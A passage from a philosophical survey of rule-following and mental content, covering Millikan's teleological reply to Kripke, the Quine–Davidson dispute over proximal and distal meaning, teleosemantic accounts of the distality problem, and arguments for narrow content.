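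Criticising Lewis, Boghossian says he can see no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. This objection has little force against Millikan in the case of the hoverfly, because she needs only the kind of naturalness that matters to causal explanations. It has more force in the case of "plus", because she has not said what the causal explanation is there.

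### Why dispositions stop at the skin

Kripke's objections apply to dispositions of every sort. Millikan adds that how an animal interacts with something distant always depends on what lies in between, such as the wind between a male hoverfly and a female. She concludes that a system's simple dispositions concern only what touches it or is inside it, so it has no simple disposition to respond to something distant.

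Equating following a rule with having a disposition therefore excludes distal rules. The hoverfly would have at most the proximal rule, and no ability to catch females. Millikan thinks this misunderstands what abilities are. Someone who knows how to sharpen a drill bit may still fail because her hands are cold, the grindstone is unfamiliar or somebody jogs her elbow. She has the ability as long as she succeeds under some normal conditions. Another person with the same ability may need a different tool, and may succeed where she fails.

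Millikan's premise seems too strong. Defenders of dispositions often appeal to dispositions that involve distant things, such as the disposition to apply the word "cat" to cats, and we can sensibly say that a male hoverfly is disposed to intercept females that fly at 8 m/s in still air. But he is just as reliably disposed to intercept blocks of wood of the right size under the same conditions. We need a reason to treat the disposition about females as the relevant one. If the reason is that he is supposed to catch females, we are using the standard that the dispositions were meant to provide. Distal dispositions may well exist, but they do not determine a distal rule by themselves, and Millikan needs only this weaker conclusion.

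### Assertability and truth

Millikan's main target is a theory of language that she attributes to Michael Dummett and Hilary Putnam. On one traditional view, a person understands a sentence if she knows its truth condition. Dummett objects that understanding is a practical ability, which must show in how people use the sentence, and that people can respond only to the evidence that reaches them, not directly to things like the weather in a distant city. He and Putnam conclude that understanding a sentence means grasping when one may assert it, given one's experiences and the other things one accepts. Putnam took this as a reason to give up his earlier belief that truth is correspondence to a world independent of our theories.

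Millikan calls rules about when to assert a sentence *proximal assertability rules*. They connect sentences with what happens at the speaker's senses and with her other thoughts. (In an earlier book, Millikan called something close to these rules "intensions", using the word in her own sense.) *Truth rules* give the conditions under which sentences are true, and Millikan thinks most of them are distal. One such rule is that, if one has reason to speak about the weather in Atlanta, one says "It is snowing in Atlanta" when and only when it is snowing there.

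She believes that Dummett and Putnam miss this possibility because they treat the ability to use a language as a set of dispositions. If the ability is instead a matter of purposes, a speaker can follow assertability rules in order to follow truth rules, just as the hoverfly turns by his formula in order to catch a female. A simple model is the rule that a worker honeybee should angle its dance 10° from the vertical if and only if there is plenty of nectar 10° off the line from the hive to the sun. This rule concerns the nectar, even though the bee has only its senses to guide it.

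Speakers who rely on evidence can fail to say what is true without misusing language. Someone with excellent evidence that it is snowing in Atlanta may be wrong, and someone with no evidence either way may stay silent when she could have said something true.

Speakers can also share truth rules without sharing assertability rules, because different means can serve the same end. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned English through touch. The experiences that led her to say that it was raining must have been unlike those of people who see and hear the rain, yet she spoke the same language. Millikan adds that no two people strictly have the same assertability rules, since each person's rules are about her own nerve endings, so their rules are at best parallel. If a person's sentences were connected only with the state of her nerves, it is hard to see why anyone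 else would take an interest in them.

Millikan also denies that agreement with a community could supply the standard for truth. Someone who uses a word differently from everyone around her has either misunderstood their language or is speaking another one, but a person can say something false without doing either. Millikan compares this to jackstraws, a game in which players try to pick up one straw without moving the rest. A player who fails does not need to learn the rules better, and the other players' agreement does not decide whether a straw moved.

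Fowke (2009), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought*, mentions a further worry about Kripke's sceptical solution. Some numbers are so large that no member of the community has ever added them, so the sceptic can ask whether the whole community means plus or quus. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein can reply that he was only describing when people accept claims about what the community means, not giving conditions under which those claims are true. But then he cannot explain what makes them true.

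Millikan's argument shows that Dummett and Putnam's conclusion does not follow just from the fact that understanding is a practical ability, but it does not establish that every sentence has a distal truth rule. It is easy to see how getting things right about snow and nectar has been useful. But if nobody could ever check whether a sentence is true, no past success can have depended on its truth. Its truth rule would have to come from the rules for its parts, which have been useful in other sentences.

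### Quine against Davidson

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson disagreed about the same choice between proximal and distal causes, applied to the meaning of sentences. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker assents to the sentence "Gavagai". Quine ties the sentence's meaning to what happens at the speaker's sensory receptors rather than to the rabbit, because a good counterfeit rabbit would have prompted the same assent and a real one in poor light might not have. For a given speaker, a sentence's *stimulus meaning* consists of the stimulations that would prompt her to assent to it and those that would prompt her to dissent.

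In "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990), Davidson called this a *proximal* theory of meaning and defended a *distal* one. On the distal theory, two speakers mean the same by their sentences if the same objects and events cause them to assent and dissent. *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo 2022) follows Davidson in finding both views in Quine's *Word and Object*. Quine wrote there that language is a social art, which people learn from cues they can all observe.

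In his main argument, Davidson imagines a speaker whose nervous system is wired so that a passing warthog gives him the same stimulations that a rabbit gives Davidson. When a warthog trots past, the man says "Gavagai!" If Davidson translates by stimulations, he must take this to mean "Lo, a rabbit", which makes the man wrong, whereas translating by distant causes makes "Gavagai" about warthogs and the man right. On the proximal theory, then, we could translate people perfectly and find that they were mistaken about almost everything around them, and we would have no reason to think that our own beliefs were any more accurate.

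Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, replies that Davidson has combined a proximal theory of meaning with a distal theory of truth. If stimulations determine what "Gavagai" means, they also determine when it is true, so a speaker who has the right stimulations speaks truly. The proximal theory therefore does not lead to scepticism. Its real fault, according to Greimann, is that the truth of "Snow is white" would depend on the speaker and not on snow, and two people who seemed to disagree about the Moon would not be talking about the same thing. This is a better objection than Davidson's. The proximal theory also implies that a person fooled by a counterfeit rabbit would speak truly, so it leaves too little room for misrepresentation.

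In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström defends Quine by arguing that the warthog case cannot arise, because a stimulus meaning is made up of one person's own receptors and nobody else can have it. Quine had seen the difficulty by 1965, when he wrote that whether people's receptors match "surely ought not to matter". Bergström suggests that two people mean the same by a sentence if they are disposed to assent to it on the same occasions, with each person's stimulations fixing her own dispositions. Davidson had already considered a theory much like this and called it a distal theory in disguise, since it matches the two people's sentences by the outside events they both respond to.

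Bergström's arguments about mistakes are better. He imagines looking out of the window and thinking that it is raining when someone is watering the lawn. The distant cause of his assent is the watering, but "It's raining" has not changed its meaning. In another example, something such as a strange pair of spectacles makes green things give a man the stimulations that red things used to give him, and he starts calling them red. Davidson's theory implies that the man's word "red" now means green. Bergström finds it more natural to say that the man has become systematically wrong about colours.

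These cases are a problem for a theory on which meaning depends on whatever now causes people to assent. Millikan's theory is also distal, but it doesn't make meaning depend on current causes. For Millikan, the purpose of the sentence "It's raining" is to correspond to rain, because that correspondence made using the sentence worthwhile. It keeps this purpose even when a garden hose prompts someone to say it. The man with the spectacles learned "red" from red things, so by her account he is now failing to follow his own rule.

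Quine later moved towards Davidson. He described his new position as intermediate, and remarked that his semantics was as distal as Davidson's, since his observation sentences are about things in the outside world. In 1996 he gave up the idea that a translator must match one person's stimulations with another's. He now held that people instead share standards of perceptual similarity, and he explained this by natural selection. Vilardo thinks the dispute with Davidson was one of the main reasons for the change. Quine's appeal to evolution is more limited than Millikan's because he uses it to explain why people's responses agree, not what those responses are about.

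### Objections to Millikan's solution

In *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, a 1994 review of her collected essays, Chemero reports that he had thought a strictly naturalistic philosopher could not explain truth as correspondence to the world, until the hoverfly paper changed his mind. But he criticises Millikan's view that representations are similar to pictures or maps. He objects that pictures are static, while a perceiving animal ignores most of what reaches its senses, produces new information and changes its perceptual state extremely fast. He thinks no set of pictures could do all this.

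Millikan's 1990 paper contains part of a reply, since she remarks there that perception typically involves active exploration. Her answer to Kripke would also hold even if Chemero were right. A male hoverfly can have the purpose of catching females without an internal picture of one, and the exemption in the quoverfly rule would be just as useless to him. The objection matters more to her explanation of truth, which requires sentences and inner states to map the world in some way.

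Fowke's own objection concerns self-knowledge. Kripke wanted a fact that would show why a person is justified in answering 125, and people usually seem to know what they mean. Millikan appeals to evolutionary history and the person's past learning, which introspection cannot reveal. A hoverfly has purposes but is not aware of them, and Fowke argues that Millikan has not explained how people are different.

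Millikan rejects the demand. She takes Wittgenstein to have shown that nothing in consciousness comes with its own interpretation. She adds that if the paradox were about what is present to the mind, nobody would have proposed dispositions as a solution. Fowke grants that she may have explained what gives thoughts their content, but he also wants an explanation of how we become aware of that content.

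Reiland distinguishes using a word from forming a mental representation. People normally use words intentionally, so a theory of word meaning should explain how the meaning guides the speaker. But forming a mental representation of something as a table cannot always be an intentional act, because acting intentionally already requires mental representations. The demand for guidance therefore applies to word meanings but not to the contents of the most basic inner states. Fowke's complaint leaves Millikan with more to explain about a person who says "plus", but it does not count against her account of a hoverfly, or of any other system that has inner states without knowing what they are about.

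## Why would an internal state be about a distant object and not the signal from it?

A moving image causes the state that sets off a male hoverfly's turn, but the state is useful to him because it helps him catch a female. Turning and catching her are both among his purposes, so we can't yet tell from his purposes whether the state represents the image or the female. The *distality problem* is to explain why a state represents a distant cause and not the nearer signals that carry information about it.

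The problem arises for people too. When someone sees a chair across the room, light from the chair reaches her eyes and makes cells in her retinas fire. Yet she perceives a solid object at a distance, not the light or the firing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that she would not otherwise try to walk over and sit on the chair.

### Dretske's bacteria

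Fred Dretske gave the problem its best-known form in 1986. In his strict sense, a state *indicates* a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, so a state cannot indicate a condition that doesn't hold. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *purpose* of indicating (he and most others in this debate say "function"). Because a state can fail to serve its purpose, it can misrepresent. His proposal is a version of *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on what states, or the systems that make and use them, were selected to do.

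Dretske tested the idea with the example of ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is misrepresentation if their internal magnets are supposed to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, since the bar magnet has changed that field and they indicate its new direction correctly.

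The general argument runs as follows:

1. A state carries information about a distant condition only by carrying information about a nearer one.
2. The state was selected for indicating the distant condition.
3. It could do this only by indicating the nearer one, so it was selected for indicating that too.
4. It therefore has the purpose of indicating both, and if content is whatever a state has the purpose of indicating, the state is no more about the distant condition than about the nearer one.

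The third step resembles Millikan's reasoning about the hoverfly. Having both purposes is not a problem for a theory of rules, but it is for a theory of content, because the bacterium near the bar magnet would be both right and wrong about where it is going.

Giving the bacteria a second sense would not make their internal state about something distant. Suppose they could also find their way down with light sensors. The state that sends them down would no longer require a magnetic signal, but it would still indicate that either the field points down or the light is dim. This either-or condition is as close to the bacteria as the magnetic field was.

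### How far away and how specific

The standard example in this debate is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether the state that triggers the snap represents a fly, frog food, food that is not infected, or just a small, dark, moving thing. On all these views, the state is about the object in front of the frog, and the disagreement is only over which property it represents that object as having. The proposal that the state represents a pattern on the frog's retina differs from them over which object the state is about.

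Artiga (2021), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy about what a state represents. *Horizontal* indeterminacy, which is the distality problem, is uncertainty about which link in the causal chain the state represents. *Vertical* indeterminacy is uncertainty about which property of that link it represents, and so about how specific the content is.

Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, observes that theories which start from what an animal can detect tend to give contents that are too close to its senses, while theories which start from what is useful to the animal tend to give contents that are too specific. For example, on a theory of the second kind, an animal looking for a mate might represent a fertile mate that will not die before reproducing.

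### Correlation alone

Eliasmith, Usher and Rupert have each defended a version of the view that a state represents whatever it correlates with best, without appealing to purposes. Artiga and Sebastián (2020), in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that on all such theories a state represents something at the wrong distance from it.

Their example is the fusiform face area, a region of the brain that most neuroscientists take to represent faces. Signals from the eyes pass through another structure, the thalamus, on the way there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a face produces a certain pattern in the thalamus nine times out of ten, that the pattern activates a state in the face area nine times out of ten, and that nothing else activates it. Then:

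- probability of the state, given the pattern = 0.9
- probability of the state, given a face = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

On Usher's theory, a state can represent something only if that thing makes the state more probable than any rival does. Here the pattern of activity in the thalamus makes the state more probable than the face does, so the state would represent that pattern. Each further link in the causal chain can fail, so a state will usually correlate best with its nearest causes.

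Eliasmith tries to block this by ruling out anything that an internal computation connects to the state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computation in terms of representation, which would make the rule circular. The rule would also leave light and "face-looking things" as candidates, since they are outside the body. And it would stop brain states from representing other brain states, which some seem to do.

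If correlation determined content, content would also depend on how common things are. The drone fly, *Eristalis tenax*, the harmless hoverfly that Thyselius and colleagues filmed, looks like a honeybee. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a predator in a place where 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are drone flies. The same internal state occurs in the predator when it meets 60% of the bees and 60% of the drone flies. Bees cause the state in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of encounters and drone flies in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so if the state means "bee", it is wrong more often than right. Yet the predator leaves the insect alone whenever the state occurs, which would be hard to explain if the state meant "harmless fly". Killing a few bees would change these percentages, but it should not change what the state represents.

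Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the theory use purposes, either alongside correlation or instead of it. This is only a start, because in Dretske's example of the bacteria, the nearer signal is also part of the purpose.

### Learning new signs

Dretske's own remedy was to restrict determinate content to creatures that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends this remedy with the example of a kangaroo rat. The rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and it can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. At any moment, only a finite list of stimuli can trigger its snake state. But the list can always grow, so over the rat's life the state represents the snake, which all the signs have in common, rather than any particular list of stimuli.

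One objection is that an open list is still a list of near signals. The state could represent "some stimulus that I have learned to respond to in this way", which would apply throughout the rat's life without referring to a snake. Barry Loewer criticised Dretske's solution in 1987, and philosophers still disagree about whether learning solves the problem.

Garson replies that contents should match purposes, and that no mechanism in the species has the purpose of responding to any particular finite list of stimuli. The mechanism's purpose is to respond to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits. This reply rules out closed lists as the content, but it doesn't seem to rule out an open-ended list, since "whatever stimuli learning recruits" itself describes near signals. Garson could add that learning recruits stimuli because they are signs of snakes. That is plausible, but then the reason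 for recruiting them is what makes the state about snakes, and the argument no longer needs the list to be open-ended, since an animal born with a fixed set of signs could have them for the same reason.

Another drawback of the remedy is that it would deny determinate content to inborn perception, including whatever sets off the hoverfly's turn. By 1988 Dretske seems to have stopped requiring learning for all determinate content. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) argues that Garson's version has an empirical problem and another with purposes that change.

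### What the state is used for

Millikan looks at what happens after the state occurs. On her theory, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. The content of the state is the condition that had to hold for past consumers to do their job in the historically usual way.

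Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar rule in general form. If a consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E by responding to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. For the frog, B is the snap and E is getting food, so R represents the presence of frog food where the tongue will land.

This explains why the frog's state is about the fly and not the light on its retina, since only the fly feeds the frog. One could object that the light also helped ancestral frogs feed, because they would not have snapped without it. Artiga answers that we should hold the state fixed and ask what else had to be true for the snap to succeed. Once the state has occurred, the light is no longer needed. If an experimenter triggered the state with an electrode while a fly was in the right place, the frog would still eat, but if a perfect image of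 a fly triggered it with no fly there, the frog would go hungry.

By the same reasoning, the bar magnet causes a real error in Dretske's bacteria. A bacterium benefits from swimming where its internal magnets pull only if there is little oxygen in that direction. The argument requires neither learning nor a reliable correlation. Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Even if clouds and aeroplanes prompted most of the eagle calls, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up saves a monkey's life only when there is an eagle.

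The main difficulty is specifying which conditions the state represents. Snapping at a fly did an ancestral frog no good if the fly was infected or a hungry crow was standing nearby, so Karen Neander objected in 1995 that the state might have to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Snapping also requires oxygen and gravity, but these are easy to exclude because they are present whether or not the frog is in the state, and so are not specific to it. Infection is harder to exclude in this way.

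Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the purpose of matching such a detailed condition only if some signal at the frog's eye carried information about it, and none does. This reply may also rule out representing food. If the frog needs a signal that separates healthy flies from infected ones to represent health, it should also need one that separates food from lead pellets to represent food, and its eye supplies neither. If a loose correlation is enough, a small dark moving image is a fair sign of uninfected food wherever most flies are healthy.

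Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu suggests that the account can also place content too far away. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a group of them to see a red flag.

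Millikan accepts this result. She argues that the properties that matter to an animal need not cause its perceptions; otherwise a tortoise could never think of something as food, since nutritiousness is invisible. Her reply shows that content can go beyond what a sense organ detects, but it doesn't make saying that the kimu are thinking about predators when they walk towards the flag any more natural.

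Neander and Schulte raise a related objection from vision science, which usually holds that the brain represents surface features, such as edges and colours, before it represents anything deeper. If states can represent only useful properties, the early stages seem not to represent edges or colours at all. Papineau's version offers a partial answer, because the consumer of a state may be another part of the visual system, whose job is to build representations of whole objects out of edges. That job succeeds only if there is an edge, so the early state represents an edge. An animal could then have one state about a shape and a later one about food. Whether a frog's brain contains such stages is a question for neuroscience.

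Nicholas Shea's account (2018) keeps Millikan's emphasis on past success but does not require separate producers and consumers, which are hard to find in a highly interconnected brain. For Shea, a system that represents must produce certain outcomes *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. It must produce them using internal components that stand in useful relations to the world. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised those outcomes.

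Often the useful relation is a correlation. A component carries information about a condition if its presence makes the condition more or less probable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* expresses as P(q|p) ≠ P(q). Such correlations are very common, so Shea counts as content only those that directly explain how the system came to achieve its outcomes. The frog's state correlates with both a retinal image and prey, but only the correlation with prey directly explains the frog's success. The correlation with the image explains it only because images of that sort go with prey. Shea's account therefore probably assigns the frog's state a content close to the one Millikan assigns, and it may share her difficulty with infected flies.

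Robustness also recalls Dretske's idea that a system needs more than one route to an object to represent it. When a plant closes its flowers, the outcome is not robust if the plant responds only to temperature changes, but it is minimally robust if the plant also responds to light. Some critics think this standard is too permissive. In replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea also answers Frances Egan's objection that contents explain nothing on his account. Her objection matters here because Shea chooses the distant cause over the near one on the grounds that it explains more.

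### What the state responds to

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to by producing that state. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to act, and the cause is always a particular property of the thing.

Experiments on toads show how to find that property. A toad's midbrain contains neurons, called T5(2) cells, whose activity normally leads it to catch prey. A worm activates them, and so does a small, elongated strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, but food without this shape and motion does not. The cells therefore respond to the worm because of its shape and motion, not because it is food. A system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had, so Neander concludes that the toad's state represents something small and elongated moving lengthwise, and that the frog's represents something small,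 dark and moving.

Neander's account rules out "uninfected fly" as the content, because frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to infection. It also implies that a frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The account still allows for misrepresentation. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs, and their states are then false. But it is less obvious than early participants in the debate assumed that a healthy frog has misperceived anything when it catches a lead pellet. Its snap failed to get food, but a snap can fail without a false perception, just as a male hoverfly can turn correctly and still not reach a female.

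The visual system was also selected for responding to patterns of light on the retina, so nothing so far rules out that its states represent those patterns. Neander therefore adds a second clause. If a system was selected for responding to both a distant cause and a nearer one, the state represents the distant cause as long as responding to the nearer one was a means to responding to the distant one, and not the other way round. Toads, for example, respond to light in order to respond to worms. This answers Dretske's argument by accepting that indicating the near signal is also a purpose, but making it subordinate to indicating the distant cause.

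Schulte devised a case in which Neander's clause lets into perception the sort of hidden property she wanted to keep out. In this case, an insect turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The potassium is one of the causes of what the toad sees, unlike the food value of an ordinary worm. The toad's visual system was therefore selected for responding to redness as a means of responding to potassium, and by Neander's clause its state represents potassium-rich food.

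Todd Ganson objects to the causal requirement itself. Animals judge an object's distance partly from visual cues that are statistically related to that distance but not caused by it. If only causes can be represented, Neander's theory has trouble explaining how animals use those cues to see distance.

### Constancy

Schulte's own solution appeals to *perceptual constancy*, in which a percept stays stable while the stimulus varies. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards a player, although its image on her retina grows. A sheet of paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room.

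Toads have size constancy. In Schulte's example, an object 1 cm high activates the T5(2) cells both when its image is 2° high and when its image is 32° high. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. A small elongated object is present every time the cells normally fire, but no single retinal pattern is, so the state represents the object.

Schulte needs two more conditions. One could still say that the state represents a long disjunction of retinal patterns (this one, or that one, or that one), so he requires the content to be the most *natural* of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. To handle the red insects, he adds that where two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one. So on his theory, the toad represents a red speck and not potassium. His theory agrees with Neander's about the frog.

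Garson argues that Dretske had already required many stimuli to be connected to one state, and that constancy is just one way of doing this. A rat that recognises a rattlesnake by sight, sound or touch does it without constancy within a single sense. Garson adds that Schulte gives no reason to require constancy in particular. Schulte can answer that his theory is only about perception within a single sense. Garson anticipates this and replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal.

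Garson also objects that Schulte's naturalness condition is *ad hoc*, added only to get the right result. This seems too harsh, because a teleosemantic theory needs to distinguish natural from gerrymandered properties anyway. Millikan already relied on that distinction to exclude the quoverfly rule, and Kim Sterelny has pointed out that excluding properties like "grue" is a problem for philosophy in general.

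The third criticism is about potassium, and Garson says that its example of the red insects does not raise the distality problem. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect. The dispute is over whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium, which is a question of specificity. Garson is right about the insects, and this somewhat weakens the criticism of Neander, whose clause may still be a good guide to which object a state is about. But Schulte thinks that smell raises the same difficulty, and Garson's point does not cover that case, because the cloud of molecules in an animal's nose is a different object from the carcass that gave them off.

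### Inverse projection

In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar objects to the central idea of Schulte's earlier proposal. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it the surface reflects. The visual system receives only the product of the two and has to work back to the surface, which is called an *inverse projection* problem. Balthazar asks how a constancy mechanism could solve this problem and finds that it has to rely on something in the stimulus that stays the same.

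His model has two surfaces side by side. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. The visual system assumes that the lighting is even and that whichever surface sends the most light to the eye is white.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
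| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

When the even light dims, half as much light reaches the eye from A, but A still looks white. This constancy works because A still reflects more light than B. In uneven light the mechanism fails, and B, the grey surface, looks white.

Whenever a surface looks white, correctly or not, it sends the eye more light than anything else in view. That is a fact about the stimulation at the eye, so the state has a proximal cause that is present every time. Schulte's argument depended on there being no such cause.

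Schulte could reply that whiteness is more natural than this relation between two patches of light. Balthazar answers that the relation is not disjunctive, and that the physical basis of colour is also relational, since an electron absorbs light of a given energy only if there is a vacant level exactly that far above its own. If we instead treat colour as a surface's disposition to reflect light, that disposition looks disjunctive because it has many different physical bases.

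Balthazar's mechanism is an early and very simple hypothesis about colour vision. Real visual systems use many features of the stimulus together, and the near property they respond to may be so complicated that the colour of a surface is more natural. But a visual system receives only stimulation, so any stable response it makes must depend on some feature of that stimulation. Constancy can therefore make the near candidate more complicated without removing it.

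The objection is much weaker against Neander's second clause. A visual system that responds to the brightest patch does so as a means of responding to white surfaces, however simple the near property is. Consumer accounts also avoid the objection, because an animal that needs a white flower gains nothing from a bright patch of light as such.

### The price of a distant content

The answers that remain therefore accept that the signal is always present, and they pick out the object by its role in an explanation rather than by a better correlation with the state. For Neander, the animal responds to the signal in order to respond to the object. For Millikan, Papineau and Shea, the object explains why acting on the state was worthwhile. Learning and constancy may be good evidence that a state has a distant content, because we would expect both if an animal needed to keep track of an object through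 changing signals, but they do not seem to give the state that content.

Both surviving approaches still need an account of how specific the content is. Neander's must explain why a state represents redness and not the potassium behind it. Her theory also covers only perception. Thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow, so concepts will need a different theory or a much-extended version of hers.

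Artiga uses the dragonfly to propose a fix for consumer accounts. Certain neurons in a dragonfly respond to small moving targets and steer it to its prey, which it catches about 95% of the time. Suppose it eats only mosquitoes. Its success then depends on the prey being small, nutritious and a mosquito. Artiga's rule is that the state represents whichever property best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small and nutritious, just as cystic fibrosis explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and low fertility. Being small does not explain why the prey is a mosquito, so the dragonfly's state represents a mosquito. Likewise, if a frog ate only flies, its state would represent a fly. The rule is harder to apply to an animal with a varied diet, whose prey may have no single property that explains all the rest.

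Karl Bergman would rather accept that the frog's state is somewhat indeterminate, in the way that the word "tree" is vague. He thinks this indeterminacy explains why philosophers have never agreed about the frog, and he sees good reason to think it does not extend to human beliefs. It seems acceptable when the choice is between "fly" and "food". It would be much harder to accept when the choice is between a fly and a retinal image, because we could then no longer say whether the animal's states are about its surroundings at all.

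In consumer accounts and in Neander's, whether a state is about the distant object or the signal depends on how the state came to exist or why the system kept using it. Two exact duplicates with different histories could therefore be in states with different contents, or one could be in a state with no such content.

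## What could narrow content be, and does anything need it?

Duplicates with different histories may differ in what their states are about, but in the same surroundings they do the same things. Putnam's Oscar, from Earth, and Twin Oscar, from Twin Earth, will both turn on a tap when thirsty, although only Oscar has ever had a thought about water. If beliefs explain what people do, the two men's beliefs seem to need some content in common. Most arguments for narrow content start from this idea.

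### Fodor's causal argument

Jerry Fodor gave an influential version in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines it in roughly these steps:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of the contents they have.
2. What a thing has the power to cause depends only on its internal properties, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in broad content.
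4. So broad content cannot be what gives mental states their power to cause behaviour, and they must also have narrow content.

Premise 1 is part of common sense, and most of the dispute is about premise 2. One reason to accept premise 2 is that causation is local. The XYZ in Twin Earth's lakes can affect what Twin Oscar does only by first affecting his body. Another reason is that we compare causal powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this does not make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, Oscar's tap gives him water and Twin Oscar's gives him XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other had been getting.

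Fodor also argued that no science should classify things by just any relation to their surroundings. In an example that Egan (1991) recounts in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while one of Fodor's dimes is heads up, and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. Fodor can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. A physics that used these kinds would be "mad", because the change makes no difference to what any particle can do.

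Burge replies that causes can be local even if we classify them by their surroundings. In Donald Davidson's example, a sunburn is a burn that the sun caused, so the same damage from a lamp would not be a sunburn. But a sunburn hurts only because of what is happening in the skin. Burge's own example is a heart and a similar organ whose purpose is to pump waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other, it would be reasonable to classify them differently, because we identify an organ's causal powers relative to its normal environment. Burge also argues that David Marr's theory of vision classifies perceptual states by their surroundings, though Segal and Egan dispute his reading of Marr.

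The two organs show that a science can have good reasons to use broad categories. The fact that an organ is a heart helps explain why the animal has it, but not why blood is moving through the animal now, since the waste pump would move it just as well. Fodor can therefore still ask what explains the twins' identical movements.

In 1991 Fodor weakened premise 2. He accepted that some relational properties, such as being a planet, do affect causal powers, and proposed a test to exclude the others. Roughly, a relational property is causally irrelevant to any outcome it is logically connected to. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) illustrates this with Oscar, who is searching for a glass of water, and Twin Oscar, who is searching for a glass of XYZ. Oscar's behaviour counts as a search for water only if thoughts about water cause it, so the difference between the searches follows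 from how we define them. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) objects that Fodor interprets his test inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wants.

By *The Elm and the Expert* (1995), Fodor no longer thought narrow content important for psychology. Chalmers attributes the change to a problem Fodor had raised in 1987, which is that narrow content as Fodor defined it is neither true nor false. Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, thinks Fodor underplayed what he was giving up. It seems to us that our thoughts would keep their contents in any surroundings. People often don't know what a word means, but it is hard to imagine not knowing the content of one's own thought.

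Fodor's argument also doesn't show that the twins share any content. They must share whatever inside them makes them turn on the tap, but this could be a brain state with no content of its own. Egan's later *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* offers a general argument for classifying psychological states narrowly, but someone could accept its conclusion and still doubt that duplicates share a way of representing the world.

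A better argument uses people who are not duplicates. In a case that Chalmers takes from David Kaplan, a man's trousers catch fire while an onlooker watches. Both believe of the same man that his trousers are on fire, but the man jumps into a river and the onlooker stays put. Conversely, two strangers who each think "I am hungry" have beliefs about different people, and both look for food. Their brains may differ in many ways, so a shared brain state does not obviously explain why they act alike, but they do seem to share a way of representing their situations. The example shows that two beliefs can be about the same person and fact and still lead to different actions, though it does not yet establish that the content the strangers share is narrow.

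### Rationality, introspection and experience

Kripke's story of Pierre (1979) raises a similar problem about rationality. Pierre grows up in France and forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London, learns English without translating from French, and forms a belief he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer to one city. The broad contents of his beliefs contradict each other, but he has not reasoned badly, and reflection alone could not reveal the contradiction. A natural response, though not Kripke's own, is that the beliefs have compatible narrow contents and that narrow content is what matters for rationality.

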